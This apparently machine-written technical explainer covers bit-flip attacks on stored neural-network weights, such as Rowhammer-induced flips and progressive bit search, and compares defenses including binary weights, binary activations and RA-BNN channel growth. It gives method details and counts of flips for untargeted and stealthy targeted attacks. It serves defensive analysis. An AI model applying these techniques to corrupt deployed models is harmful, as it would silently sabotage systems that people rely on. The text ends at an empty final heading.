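# Weight Representations and Network Architectures That Resist Bit-Flip Attacks

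## What a flipped bit does to a stored weight

A bit-flip attack changes a few stored bits of a neural network's parameters so that the network fails or misbehaves. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. The last layer outputs the answer, such as a label for a photograph or the next word of a sentence. After training, the weights are stored in memory as ones and zeros, and the computer reads them for every input, so anyone who can alter these bits can alter the answers without touching the inputs or the program.

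Attackers can cause such flips in real hardware, notably through Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighboring rows. Rowhammer also works on graphics-card memory. With the card's error correction switched off, *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) lowered the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 percentage points with a single flip in each. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced 500 to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks on graphics cards, and some of those flips got past error correction.

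That leaves a reason to build networks that tolerate wrong weights. Designers have tried weights with only two or three possible values, training that clusters the weights, rotations that spread a layer's load, limits on the values passed between layers, spare copies, and randomized inference. Looking at a single weight and its storage format is the easiest way to see why any of these might help.

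### Floating-point weights

Training usually produces weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent E, and 23 hold a fraction m (the mantissa). Together they stand for

$$w = (-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 1.m \times 2^{E-127}$$

The number 0.5 is 1.0 × 2⁻¹, so E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the leading zero changes E to 254, which makes the weight 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The same flip multiplies almost any weight smaller than 1 by 2¹²⁸, and it turns a weight between 1 and 2 into infinity or the code for "not a number". Flipping one of the lowest mantissa bits changes a weight like 0.15625 by less than a millionth.

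In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) flipped bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers, testing every bit in the small ones and a sample in the large ones. In most of the classifiers, 40% to 50% of the parameters contained a bit whose flip alone reduced accuracy by more than a tenth. Where they counted harmful flips by direction, every one turned a 0 into a 1. The reverse flip only shrinks the weight. Trained weights lie mostly between −1 and 1, so shrinking one usually changes it by less than 1, and flipping its sign usually changes it by less than 2. Lin and colleagues also found that the damage depended on which bit flipped in 16-bit floats. Flips in the top exponent bit, which change a weight by a factor of 65,536, reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 80.26% to below 0.1%, while flips in the mantissa changed no model's accuracy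 by more than 0.1 percentage points.

### Integer weights

Deployed networks often use quantization instead, which stores each weight as a small integer q and multiplies it by a shared scale s, the number that converts stored integers back into real weight values. With eight bits b₇ … b₀ in two's complement, the usual format for signed integers, the weight is

$$w = s\,q, \qquad q = -2^{7}b_7 + \sum_{i=0}^{6} 2^{i} b_i$$

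Each bit contributes its own term and nothing else, so flipping bit k changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = \pm\, s \cdot 2^{k}$$

For bits 0 to 6 the sign is plus when a 0 becomes a 1. For bit 7, the most significant bit, it is the other way round, because that bit carries a negative value and so decides the sign of the integer. Take s = 0.01 and q = 3, stored as 00000011:

| Flipped bit | New integer | New weight | Change |
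|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 0.03 | |
| 0 | 2 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.11 | +0.08 |
| 6 | 67 | 0.67 | +0.64 |
| 7 | −125 | −1.25 | −1.28 |

An 8-bit integer stays between −128 and 127 whichever of its bits flip, so it can't jump to values near 10³⁸ as a floating-point weight can. This limit prevents much of the damage. In a small digit classifier, Hong and colleagues found that 49% of the floating-point parameters were vulnerable to a single flip, but none of the 8-bit ones were.

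A single flip can still change a weight by a fairly large amount, though. Quantizers commonly choose s so that the largest weight in the layer is stored as 127. Flipping the top bit then changes any weight by 128/127 of that largest weight. Many weights are near zero, and this flip makes them about as large as any in the layer. Using fewer bits does not help. With four bits, the largest weight is stored as 7 and the top bit is worth 8, so the change is 8/7 of the largest weight, which is if anything slightly worse. Because the whole layer shares s, one unusually large weight increases the change for all the others.

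### Who chooses the bits

The harm from a given number of flips depends enormously on how somebody, or nobody, picked them.

Worn or underpowered memory can flip bits at random. The usual measure of these faults is the bit error rate, the probability that any given stored bit flips. Multiplying it by the number of bits gives the expected number of flips. Networks tolerate random flips fairly well. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier test in which random errors in 2,600 of 2.5 million parameters reduced a classifier's accuracy by no more than 5%.

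An untargeted attack aims to lower accuracy on all inputs, often to chance. The standard algorithm is progressive bit search, which Rakin, He and Fan, in *Bit-Flip Attack*, introduced in 2019. It runs a small batch of inputs through the network (256 images in their larger experiments) and computes the gradient of the loss for every stored bit, that is, how steeply the network's error would rise if the bit's value changed. By the chain rule this gradient has size

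$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k}\right| = s\,2^{k}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|$$

so within a weight the top bit always ranks highest. In each layer the search takes the highest-ranked bit that it can flip in the harmful direction, flips it, records the actual loss, and puts it back. The trial is necessary because a gradient describes small changes and a top-bit flip is not small. After trying every layer, the search keeps the flip that raised the loss most and starts again from the damaged network. The attacker needs the weights, but neither the training data nor correct labels, since the intact network's own outputs can serve as the reference.

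Their best-known result concerns ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Quantizing the network's weights from floating point to 8 bits lowered its accuracy from 69.8% to 69.5%. Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million then lowered it to 0.1%, which is random guessing. A hundred random flips in the same network lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The bit error rate was about one in a million for the random flips and about one in seven million for the chosen ones, so one can infer very little about a design's tolerance for chosen faults from its tolerance for random ones.

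Attacks that choose which bits to flip are usually measured by flips to chance, the number of flips needed to bring accuracy down to random guessing. Rakin and colleagues stopped counting once accuracy fell below 0.2% on ImageNet or below 11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes where guessing gives 10%. On CIFAR-10 they compared networks with 4-, 6- and 8-bit weights and found no clear relation between the number of bits and the number of flips, which is roughly what one would expect from the arithmetic of the scale. Most runs needed fewer than 20 flips regardless of the format.

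Flips to chance depends on the search used to find the flips. Progressive bit search greedily takes the best single flip at each step instead of looking for the smallest set, so a better search may need fewer flips. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, took 64 candidate bits from each of five search methods and flipped them one at a time in 8-bit language models. They measured the damage partly by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Llama-2-7B started with a perplexity of about 8. Of the 64 bits from the AttentionBreaker method, 61 raised it above 1,000, compared with 2 of the 64 from progressive bit search. On Gemma-2-2B, none of the AttentionBreaker bits did so, compared with 3 from progressive bit search. Flipping bits one at a time is a little unfair to progressive bit search, which picks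 bits to work together, but the results are a good reason not to trust a defense tested against only one kind of search.

The same experiment shows how accuracy can understate damage. Nearly all the AttentionBreaker bits reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy on a multiple-choice exam by less than half. But the intact model scored only 47.1% on the exam's four-option questions, so a drop to the 25% expected from guessing would be a relative loss of 47%.

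A targeted attack forces chosen inputs into a chosen class while other inputs stay correct. It is measured by the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output, and by the accuracy on all other inputs. The number of flips needed to reduce accuracy to chance is the wrong measure here, since overall accuracy need not collapse. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) adapted progressive bit search by changing its loss to combine one term for the chosen misclassification with another for correct answers elsewhere. About 27 flips in an 8-bit ResNet-18 made it classify every test photograph of a hen as "goose" and lowered overall accuracy from 69% to about 59%. The success rate was measured on only 25 held-out photographs. An operator might notice the ten-point drop in accuracy, but would miss the attack if they watched only for total failure.

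A defense-aware attack, whatever its aim, is computed by someone who knows the defense and its settings. Many defenses look strong against flips computed on the undefended network but much weaker once the attacker repeats the search on the defended one. Rakin and colleagues tried to harden a network by training it with one flipped bit in every batch, but a new search on the hardened network still broke it. They attributed the failure to the size of the search space, since training against several of the 93 million bits leaves many others to flip.

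*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attack that requires knowing only the network's architecture. It targets the biases and normalization weights, which quantized networks keep at higher precision.

### From the changed weight to the wrong answer

A flipped bit's effect passes through several stages before it reaches the output, and each family of designs intervenes at one or two of them. Most of these designs constrain the network even when nobody is attacking it, so any loss of clean accuracy (the accuracy with no flips present) matters when evaluating them.

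The damage from a flipped bit depends first on how much it changes the stored value. Binary weights take only two values, plus or minus a shared magnitude, so a flip can only change the sign. Ternary weights add zero as a third value. Piecewise clustering is a milder change that keeps the 8-bit format but trains positive weights toward one mean and negative weights toward another. This removes the outsized weights that enlarge the quantization scale, and clipping has a similar purpose.

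The effect of a flipped bit on a layer's output also depends on the input. If a layer computes $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij} x_j$ and a flip changes $W_{ij}$ by Δ, the output $y_i$ changes by Δ·$x_j$, so an error in the weight has no effect when the input is zero. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, a few activation channels (single coordinates of the vector passed between layers) carry values far larger than the rest, and errors in the weights that multiply them do disproportionate damage. Wang and colleagues suggest that differences in these outliers partly explain why Gemma-2-2B held up better than the other models they tested, but they did not test this hypothesis. Rotating the weights and activations spreads the large values over many channels.

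Later layers may block the error or pass it on. Most image classifiers apply ReLU between layers, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so it often blocks large negative errors. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with PReLU, which lets negative values through, the share of vulnerable parameters in a small network rose from 50% to 99%. Large positive errors pass through ReLU unchanged. Range restriction limits these errors by replacing any activation outside its normal bounds with a value within those bounds.

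The damage also depends on which layer the flip is in. Rakin and colleagues found that 20 flips in the first layer of VGG-16, another image classifier, reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to chance, whereas 20 flips in the last layer left it at 84.61%. An error near the input passes through more layers that can amplify it. They caution that this pattern does not hold for every architecture. In ResNets, whose shortcut connections carry values around layers, the search spread its flips more evenly. An early exit, which returns a prediction from a small classifier attached to an intermediate layer, is unaffected by flips in later layers.

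Triple modular redundancy can still correct an error that gets past all this. It runs three copies of a part and takes the majority result, so the attacker has to corrupt two copies in a compatible way. A related approach that needs fewer resources uses a small checker network that compares its own answer with the main one. Making a network larger doesn't provide the same protection, at least in floating point. When Hong and colleagues doubled the width of a network's layers, the share of vulnerable parameters stayed at 50% because the extra weights could not override the corrupted one.

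The attacker's remaining obstacle is that a progressive search works only if the network that runs is the one they analyzed, with the chosen bits where they expect them. Random early exits, dummy operations and moving weights around in memory all make this less likely. Hong and colleagues' results for a floating-point VGG-16 indicate how much damage an attacker can still do without that knowledge. An attacker who can hit the top exponent bit of a weight, without knowing which weight, does serious damage 42% of the time. For an attacker who cannot choose the bit either, they conservatively estimate 1.32% per flip. This kind of randomness doesn't help against random faults, which don't depend on prediction. Measuring its value against an attacker who can try many times, or who plans for the average case, requires a test in which the attacker knows about the defense.

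## Networks with binary weights

Binary weights limit the damage from a bit flip by restricting how much it can change a weight. The weights in a layer share a magnitude α, and memory holds only a sign for each one, so flipping that sign bit can only switch the weight between +α and −α.

Reducing a trained network's weights to their signs removes so much information that accuracy usually collapses, so the network has to learn with binary weights from the start. *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) proposed this binarization-aware training as a defense, along with a milder method called piecewise clustering.

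### How the training works

Training makes many tiny adjustments, and a weight with two possible values can't take a tiny adjustment. The usual solution is to keep two versions of each weight. One is an ordinary floating-point number w, which exists only during training and accumulates the small changes. The other is the binary weight, which the training program computes afresh at every step:

$$\hat w_i = \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(w_i), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

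The mean absolute value is a sensible choice for α because it minimizes the total squared difference between the original and binary weights. For example, a layer with the weights 0.30, −0.10, 0.05 and −0.25 has a mean absolute value of 0.175, so its binary weights are 0.175, −0.175, 0.175 and −0.175.

In the forward pass the network uses only the binary weights, so the loss measures how well the binary network performs. The backward pass runs into a problem with the sign function, which is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero. Its true derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and no adjustment would ever reach w. The standard fix, the straight-through estimator, treats the slope as 1 (often only while w stays within a fixed range) and applies the binary weight's gradient directly to the floating-point weight:

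$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat w_i}$$

Ordinary quantized training has the same problem with rounding, and Rakin and colleagues solved it the same way for their 8-bit networks. Suppose each gradient step lowers the third weight in the toy layer by 0.02. After three steps, its floating-point copy has gone from 0.05 to −0.01, and the binary weight changes sign. The first weight, at 0.30, would need 16 such steps. The floating-point copy therefore records how strongly training has pushed each weight toward one sign.

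After training, the floating-point copies are no longer needed, and the deployed network uses only the signs and one α per layer. ResNet-20, a small 20-layer classifier used in most of these experiments, has about 0.27 million weights, which take up roughly 270 kilobytes at 8 bits each and 34 kilobytes as signs. The magnitudes α still need more than one bit each, so they remain a possible target.

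Binary weights reduce accuracy. Rakin and colleagues, who used He and colleagues' network configurations for their targeted attacks, measured 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the 8-bit ResNet-20 and 88.24% for the binary one. The binary network was 3.7 percentage points less accurate, which means it made about 45% more mistakes.

### How far one flip moves a weight

Suppose that a layer's weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Their mean absolute value is then σ√(2/π), about 0.80σ, and a binary flip changes a weight by twice that:

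$$2\alpha = 2\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 1.60\,\sigma$$

In an 8-bit layer whose largest weight is 4σ, a top-bit flip changes a weight by

$$128 \cdot \frac{4\sigma}{127} \approx 4.03\,\sigma$$

The binary flip is smaller by a factor of about 2.5. Larger outliers would widen the gap, but the advantage is still smaller than one might expect from the word "binary".

Flipping a binary weight cannot produce an outlier, which can matter a great deal in practice. The code for He and colleagues' experiments, *Bit-Flips Attack and Defense* by elliothe, includes logs of attacks on 8-bit networks. In one, the second flip changed a weight in ResNet-18 from −1 to 127. In another, a single flip changed a weight in MobileNet-V2, a compact classifier, from −41 to 87 and reduced ImageNet accuracy from 71.1% to 0.2%.

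How many more flips should an attacker need, then? If damage is proportional to the change in the weight, the answer is 2.5 times as many. There is also a case for squaring that figure. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, approximate the harm from changing a weight in a trained network. At the end of training the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so the curvature H of the loss determines most of the harm:

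$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2} H (\Delta w)^2$$

On this estimate, a change 2.5 times as large does about 6.4 times the damage. The approximation is best for small changes and gets worse after a few flips, when the gradient is no longer near zero, so the true ratio of damage might be anywhere between 2.5 and 6.4. It might even be slightly below 2.5, because normalization layers rescale a layer's outputs and the typical weight in the binary layer is also smaller (0.80σ rather than σ). Relative to the typical weight, one flip is only twice as large as the other.

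Binary weights also limit the attacker to moving each weight in only one direction. In an 8-bit layer, the attacker can usually move a weight either way. For example, flipping the top bit of a small positive weight lowers it by 4σ, and flipping the next bit raises it by 2σ. A binary weight of +α can only be lowered, so an attacker who would gain by raising it has no bit to flip. This rules out roughly half of the changes an attacker might want.

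Random faults should also do less harm in the binary layer. For a bit error rate p, the expected squared change per weight is about 2.5pσ² there and about 21.7pσ² in the 8-bit layer, which is 8.5 times as much. All eight bits contribute to the change in the 8-bit layer, but most of it comes from the top two.

### The first results, and two different counts

He et al. reported gains far larger than any of these estimates. With the defense, the untargeted attack needed 19.3 times as many flips to bring ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 11%. For VGG-11, an 11-layer classifier without shortcut connections, the defense increased the number of flips needed by a factor of 480.1.

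The size of the flip can't explain this. If damage were proportional to the change, the factor of 19.3 for ResNet-20 would require the largest weight in the 8-bit layers to be about 31σ, and the factor of 480.1 for VGG-11 would require 766σ. The squared estimate still leaves a factor of about 3 unexplained for ResNet-20 and about 75 for VGG-11. Flip size also doesn't explain why VGG-11 gains 25 times as much as ResNet-20.

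Part of the remainder could come from training. A binary network has to spread its computation over many weights of equal size, so no single weight can become indispensable by being large. Signs also keep changing during training, which may favor solutions that tolerate a few wrong signs. But the remainder could equally come from progressive bit search, which would make binary networks look safer than they are if it performs especially badly on them.

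There is direct evidence that the count is unstable. Later papers cite 541 flips for He and colleagues' binary ResNet-20, but in 2021 several of the same researchers reported only 89 for a ResNet-20 with binary weights. The larger number doesn't appear to be a copying error, because it is consistent with the published ratio of 19.3. Rakin and colleagues' untargeted attack reduced an 8-bit ResNet-20's accuracy to 10.27% with 28 flips, and 541 divided by 28 is 19.3.

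The two counts most likely differ because they describe different networks. The one that needed 89 flips had a clean accuracy of 89.01%, against 92.7% for its 8-bit counterpart, whereas Rakin and colleagues give 88.24% and 91.9% for the earlier pair. Both binary networks lost about 3.7 points to binarization, so the later network's weaker protection did not come with a smaller loss of accuracy. The stopping rule probably matters less. The 11% threshold used by He and colleagues is already close to chance, so the 2021 attack would have had to stop at an accuracy far above chance to explain a sixfold difference.

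The settings of the search may matter more. The released code lets the user choose how many images the attack uses and how many candidate bits it considers, and the log of the ResNet-18 attack shows 128 images and 10 candidates. In a binary layer, each bit's gradient is 2α times the gradient of its weight, with the same α throughout, so there is no most significant bit with a larger multiplier. Many candidates may look almost equally good at first, and the search can take quite different paths. This would make the count noisy even for a single network.

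The same 2021 work reported a gain of 4 to 28 times from binary weights. That range includes the 19.3-fold gain for ResNet-20, but the 480.1-fold gain for VGG-11 is far above it. The multiplier for binary weights can therefore differ by a factor of more than a hundred, depending on which result is quoted.

### Targeted attacks need far fewer flips

*T-BFA* provides a better test because Rakin and colleagues ran the same three attacks on the 8-bit and the binary ResNet-20. The first makes the network assign every image to one chosen class. The second makes it assign images from one class to a different class, regardless of the effect on other images. The third is a stealthy version of the second, designed to also keep the other images correctly classified.

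| Attack | Flips, 8-bit | Flips, binary | Success rate, binary | Accuracy afterwards, 8-bit | Accuracy afterwards, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images to one class | 5.2 | 35.5 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| One class to another | 4.4 | 17 | 100% | 49.0% | 61.94% |
| One class to another, stealthy | 3.6 | 16 | 98.4% | 66.3% | 72.98% |

Attacking the binary network takes 3.9 to 6.8 times as many bit flips, but every attack still succeeds almost completely. Rakin and colleagues summarize the increase as about fivefold and consider even 36 flips practical for an attacker.

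An operator who monitors overall accuracy would see a smaller drop from the stealthy attack on the binary network than on the 8-bit one. The attack lowered accuracy on other images by about 15 points on the binary network and more than 25 on the 8-bit network. The binary network's smaller flips are harder to turn into a misclassification, but they also reduce accuracy on other images less.

Sending all images to one class also reduces accuracy to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 because its ten classes are equally common. On the binary ResNet-20, this attack took about 36 flips. The untargeted search used 541, apparently on the same network or a very similar one, so most of its flips were unnecessary.

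One likely reason the targeted attack needs fewer flips, despite its more demanding goal, is the difference in loss functions. The untargeted attack raises the loss on its batch of images, and it can keep doing so by making the network more confident in answers that are already wrong, which doesn't reduce accuracy any further. In the targeted attack, the loss for an image approaches zero once the network assigns it to the chosen class, so the search then concentrates on the remaining images.

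Attacking the final layer is also efficient. This layer computes a score for each class by multiplying the features from the previous layer by that class's weights and adding up the results. ResNet-20 has 64 of these features, and ReLU ensures that none is negative. Changing any of the chosen class's weights from −α to +α therefore raises its score or leaves it unchanged for every image. If about half of the 64 weights start out negative, about 32 flips make them all positive. The measured 35.5 flips is close to this, although that could be a coincidence. On 8-bit networks, Rakin and colleagues found that more than 90% of this attack's flips were in the final layer. When they ruled out flips there, the attacks still succeeded with fewer than 30 additional flips.

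This also helps show which layers were binary. Designers of binary networks often keep the first and last layers at higher precision to preserve accuracy. If the final layer had still used 8-bit weights, the attack could have succeeded there with around five flips, as it did on the ordinary 8-bit network. It needed 35.5, which suggests that the final layer was binary too, unless the search excluded it. The instructions for the released code are consistent with this. They convert every convolution and fully connected layer for 8-bit attacks, and they produce the binary ResNet-20 by replacing the quantization module with a binarization module.

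With the same search on both networks, the gain in flips needed to reduce accuracy to chance is 6.8, close to the 6.4 from the squared estimate. Both numbers are rough, so I would not read much into their agreement, but it does mean that ResNet-20 offers little evidence of resilience beyond what the smaller flips provide.

### Ten sign flips in a binary ResNet-18

Galil and colleagues found networks to be much more vulnerable, using a much simpler attack. Their attacker can change stored weights but has no data and never runs the network. The attack ranks the weights in the first ten layers by absolute value and reverses the signs of the largest. In convolutional networks, it flips at most one weight per kernel (the small filter that a layer slides across the image), because two flips in the same kernel can partly cancel. A stronger variant refines the ranking with one forward and one backward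 pass on random input. With ten flips, most of the 48 ImageNet classifiers they tested lost over 60% of their accuracy.

They also applied the attack to a binary ResNet-18 and concluded that binarization alone offers "negligible protection". The losses below are relative to each network's clean accuracy. The floating-point figures come from their ImageNet tests of the version without the extra pass.

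| Sign flips | Loss, binary ResNet-18 | Loss, floating-point ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 12.90% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 60.71% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 90.35% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 96.50% | 70.6% |

The binary network did worse than the ordinary one from the third flip on. This is strange, because reversing the sign of a 4σ weight in floating point changes it by 8σ, five times as much as a flip changes a binary weight.

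The short appendix with this result leaves out the dataset, the clean accuracy and which layers were binary. The dataset can't plausibly be CIFAR-10, because a network that started at 90% accuracy and lost 96.5% of it would be right about 3% of the time, well below the 10% it would get by giving the same answer to every image. A dataset with many more classes, such as ImageNet, fits better. The training recipe also differed from He and colleagues', since it came from later work on networks with binary activations as well as binary weights.

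The attack ranks weights by size, but all the weights in a binary layer have the same absolute value, so the ranking doesn't show which to flip. The attack would have to pick arbitrarily among them or favor whichever layer has the largest α. A typical early kernel in ResNet-18 has 576 weights. Flipping one weight in each of ten such kernels is a very small change, and it's hard to see how arbitrary flips could destroy the network when a gradient search on the much smaller ResNet-20 needed dozens or more.

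A more plausible explanation is that some of the early layers weren't binary. If the first layer kept its floating-point weights, ranking weights by size could have directed the attack at them, and the experiment would have measured the weakness of an unprotected layer. Galil and colleagues also found that flips in early layers do disproportionate damage. Repeating the experiment with flips restricted to binary weights would show whether this explanation is correct.

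If this explanation is right, binary weights themselves give more than "negligible" protection, but many networks called binary may not. An attacker can choose which layer to target, so a few thousand floating-point weights in the input layer can undo the benefit of millions of binary weights in later layers.

For a ResNet-20 whose layers are all binary, the most defensible figure is the four- to sevenfold increase in required flips that Rakin and colleagues measured, from about five to at most a few dozen. The result of 541 flips shows only how poorly one untargeted search performed. The 480-fold gain on VGG-11 came from the same kind of search, and Rakin and colleagues' comparison with binary weights covered only ResNet-20. Until someone tries a stronger attack on the binary VGG-11, that gain is best treated as an upper limit on the protection.

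## Networks with binary weights and binary activations

A flipped binary weight changes its neuron's sum by a fixed amount. With ReLU between the layers, an active neuron passes this error on in full, and the errors from many flips can add up. A binary activation compares the sum with a threshold and passes on only +1 or −1, so a flipped weight affects the next layer only if it pushes the sum across the threshold.

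### How a threshold absorbs errors

Suppose a neuron has nine inputs and nine weights, each +1 or −1. (The example omits the shared magnitude α, which rescales the sum but can't change its sign.) If eight of the products are +1 and one is −1, the sum is 7 and the neuron outputs +1. Flipping a weight behind one of the positive products lowers the sum to 5, but the output is still +1, so the next layer's input doesn't change. With ReLU, that input would have dropped from 7 to 5.

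On another input, five products are +1 and four are −1, so the sum is 1. If the flipped weight contributes one of the +1 products, the sum drops to −1 and the output changes. When the sum is 7, it takes four such flips to change the output.

Flipping one weight generally changes a neuron's output less often when the neuron adds up more products. If each product were independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, a flip would change this neuron's output for 27% of inputs, compared with about 3% for a 3×3 filter over 64 channels, which adds up 576 products. These numbers are only a rough guide, because an attacker chooses which weight to flip and the products in a trained network are correlated.

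In practice, a normalization layer usually sets the threshold, and its parameters tend to stay in floating point. Ghavami, Shahidzadeh and colleagues (2024) found in *ZOBNN* that random faults in floating-point parameters like these did more harm than faults in the binary convolutions.

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derive the same effect for random faults. With a step function that outputs 0 or 1, the expected squared error in a neuron's output is the probability that the fault moves the sum across the threshold. With ReLU, this error can grow with the square of the error in the sum. They also tested small floating-point networks with one hidden layer that differed only in their activation function. Under random flips, the networks with ReLU failed first and those with a sign or step function lasted longest.

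### Flips to chance with binary activations

Rakin, Yang and colleagues provide the main evidence on bit flips chosen by an attacker, in *RA-BNN* (2021) and its revised version (2025). They ran progressive bit search on three CIFAR-10 classifiers. Each table cell gives the number of flips needed to reduce accuracy to chance, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Network | 8-bit weights | Binary weights | Binary weights and activations |
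|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 28 (92.7%) | 89 (89.01%) | 1,080 (82.33%) |
| Small VGG | 34 (93.47%) | 48 (92.30%) | 1,969 (88.75%) |
| ResNet-18 | 17 (93.74%) | 157 (93.70%) | 666 (91.10%) |

Adding binary activations to binary weights multiplied the number of flips an attack needed by 12 for ResNet-20, 41 for the small VGG and 4 for ResNet-18. The combined gain from binary weights and activations over 8-bit weights was more consistent, at 39, 58 and 39 times. Binary weights alone barely helped the small VGG, which is another reason to doubt the 480-fold gain that He and colleagues reported for VGG-11. None of the networks combined binary activations with 8-bit weights, so it's unclear how much protection binary activations would give on their own.

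ResNet-20, the smallest network, misclassified 17.7% of images in fully binary form, about 2.4 times the 7.3% it misclassified at 8 bits. With 2-bit weights and activations, Rakin and colleagues found that it still misclassified 14.5% and failed after 74 bit flips, so nearly all of the protection came from going from two bits to one.

### How RA-BNN grows a binary network

RA-BNN (robust and accurate binary neural network) adds channels to recover the lost accuracy. Channels are the separate outputs that a convolution layer computes with its filters. Rakin and colleagues first called this procedure Early Growth and later RA-Growth.

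They begin by binarizing the weights of every layer, including the first and last. They also binarize all activations except the input image and the features that enter the final classification layer.

The sign function's zero slope now blocks training through the activations as well as the weights. In the 2025 version, both pass through a curve that slowly hardens into a sign function. At step i of T, the curve is

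$$f(z) = \begin{cases} k\left(\sqrt{2}\,t z - \operatorname{sign}(z)\,\tfrac{t^2 z^2}{2}\right) & |z| < \sqrt{2}/t \\ k \operatorname{sign}(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$t = 10^{-2+3i/T}, \qquad k = \max(1/t,\,1)$$

At the start, t is 0.01, and f is nearly a straight line over any range the network is likely to use. By the end, t is 10, and f equals +1 or −1 unless z is within 0.14 of zero.

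The growing stage starts from the network at its ordinary width. Each possible channel j has a mask m that is either 0 or 1, and the layer computes

$$h_j = \operatorname{Conv}(h_{\text{in}},\; w_j \, m_j)$$

A mask of 0 removes the channel, and a layer gains a channel when its mask first switches to 1. A two-valued mask is as hard to train as a two-valued weight, so each mask has a real number r behind it. A logistic function converts r into a value π between 0 and 1, and the Gumbel-Sigmoid function then adds noise:

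$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(\log \pi + g_0 - g_1)/\tau\right)}$$

Here g₀ and g₁ are random draws from a Gumbel distribution, and τ is a temperature that controls how sharply p moves toward 0 or 1. The forward pass rounds p to get the mask, while the gradient goes through the unrounded p and adjusts r. The noise makes training occasionally try a channel that it would otherwise have left off. (As printed, the formula switches a channel on with probability π/(1+π), which can't exceed one half. The usual form has log π − log(1−π) in place of log π and gives probability π, so this may be a misprint.)

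Growth stops once the channel count settles, which happens early in training. The second stage discards the channels whose masks are 0 and retrains the remaining weights without masks. Both stages minimize only the classification loss, so neither optimizes directly for tolerance of bit flips, and any extra robustness comes from the network's width.

Choosing channels individually keeps the network smaller than uniform widening would. A layer's weight count is proportional to its input channels times its output channels, so tripling the width everywhere makes the network nine times as large, which is larger than the 8-bit version. The grown ResNet-20 is seven times as large as the ungrown one.

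### What the added width contributes

The 2025 results under the untargeted attack, which stopped at 5,000 flips, are as follows. All the networks have binary weights and activations.

| Network | Clean accuracy, ungrown → grown | Size of grown network | Ungrown, after attack | Grown, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 82.33% → 90.18% | 7× | chance at 1,080 flips | chance at 1,150 flips |
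| Small VGG, CIFAR-10 | 88.75% → 91.75% | 5.6× | chance at 1,969 flips | 80.39% at 5,000 flips |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.10% → 92.92% | 2.8× | chance at 666 flips | 39.90% at 5,000 flips |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 51.9% → 60.9% | 6.2× | 4.3% at 5,000 flips | 37.1% at 5,000 flips |

Growing the networks raised their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 2 to 8 percentage points. All four grown networks still use less memory than their 8-bit versions, but the ImageNet network saves only about a fifth (roughly 9.1 megabytes against 11.7). Its accuracy is also about eight points below the 8-bit version's 69.1%.

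The effect on robustness varies much more. The 2021 version reported 2,519 flips for the grown ResNet-20 and claimed more than 125 times the resistance of an 8-bit network, which failed after 20 flips. Compared with the ungrown binary network, the gain was about 2.3-fold, or 6% using the revised count of 1,150. On ResNet-20, then, nearly all of the resistance came from binarization, while the added width improved accuracy.

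Even that may overstate the benefit of the added width. In 2021, an attack that aimed to send every image to one class needed 529 flips on the ungrown ResNet-20 and only 226 on the grown one. Such an attack also reduces accuracy to 10%, so 226 is a better estimate than 2,519 of the flips needed to bring the grown network down to chance. Growth did help the other two CIFAR-10 networks. It raised the number of flips the same attack needed on ResNet-18 from 493 to 4,230, and the small VGG, which had failed after 3,956 flips, kept 70.47% accuracy after 5,000 once grown.

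Widening a network does little without binarization. Quadrupling the channels of an 8-bit ResNet-20 raised its flip count only from 28 to 36. In a binary network, extra inputs make each sum less sensitive to any one weight, but the coin-toss estimate predicts only a modest gain. ResNet-18 grew to 2.8 times its size, which made a typical layer about 1.7 times as wide. By that estimate, the chance that one flip crosses a threshold should have fallen by a factor of 1.3, but the measured gain was at least 7.5-fold.

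On ImageNet, the 5,000 flips hit about one weight in 2,300 in the ungrown network and one in 14,600 in the grown one. Comparing the networks at the same number of flips is a fair measure of security against an attacker whose effort grows with each flip, but random faults hit a larger network more often. Bacellar and colleagues found that wider floating-point networks degraded faster at the same bit error rate.

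Rakin and colleagues consider the attack defeated if a network survives 5,000 flips, because an earlier experiment on protected memory took about 95 hours to flip 91 bits. At that rate, 5,000 flips would take around seven months. GPUThor's far higher flip counts on graphics cards make this limit look less secure, although flipping particular bits is harder than flipping many. A ResNet-18 whose accuracy has dropped from 92.92% to 39.90% is also no longer much use as a classifier.

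### An attack designed for binary networks

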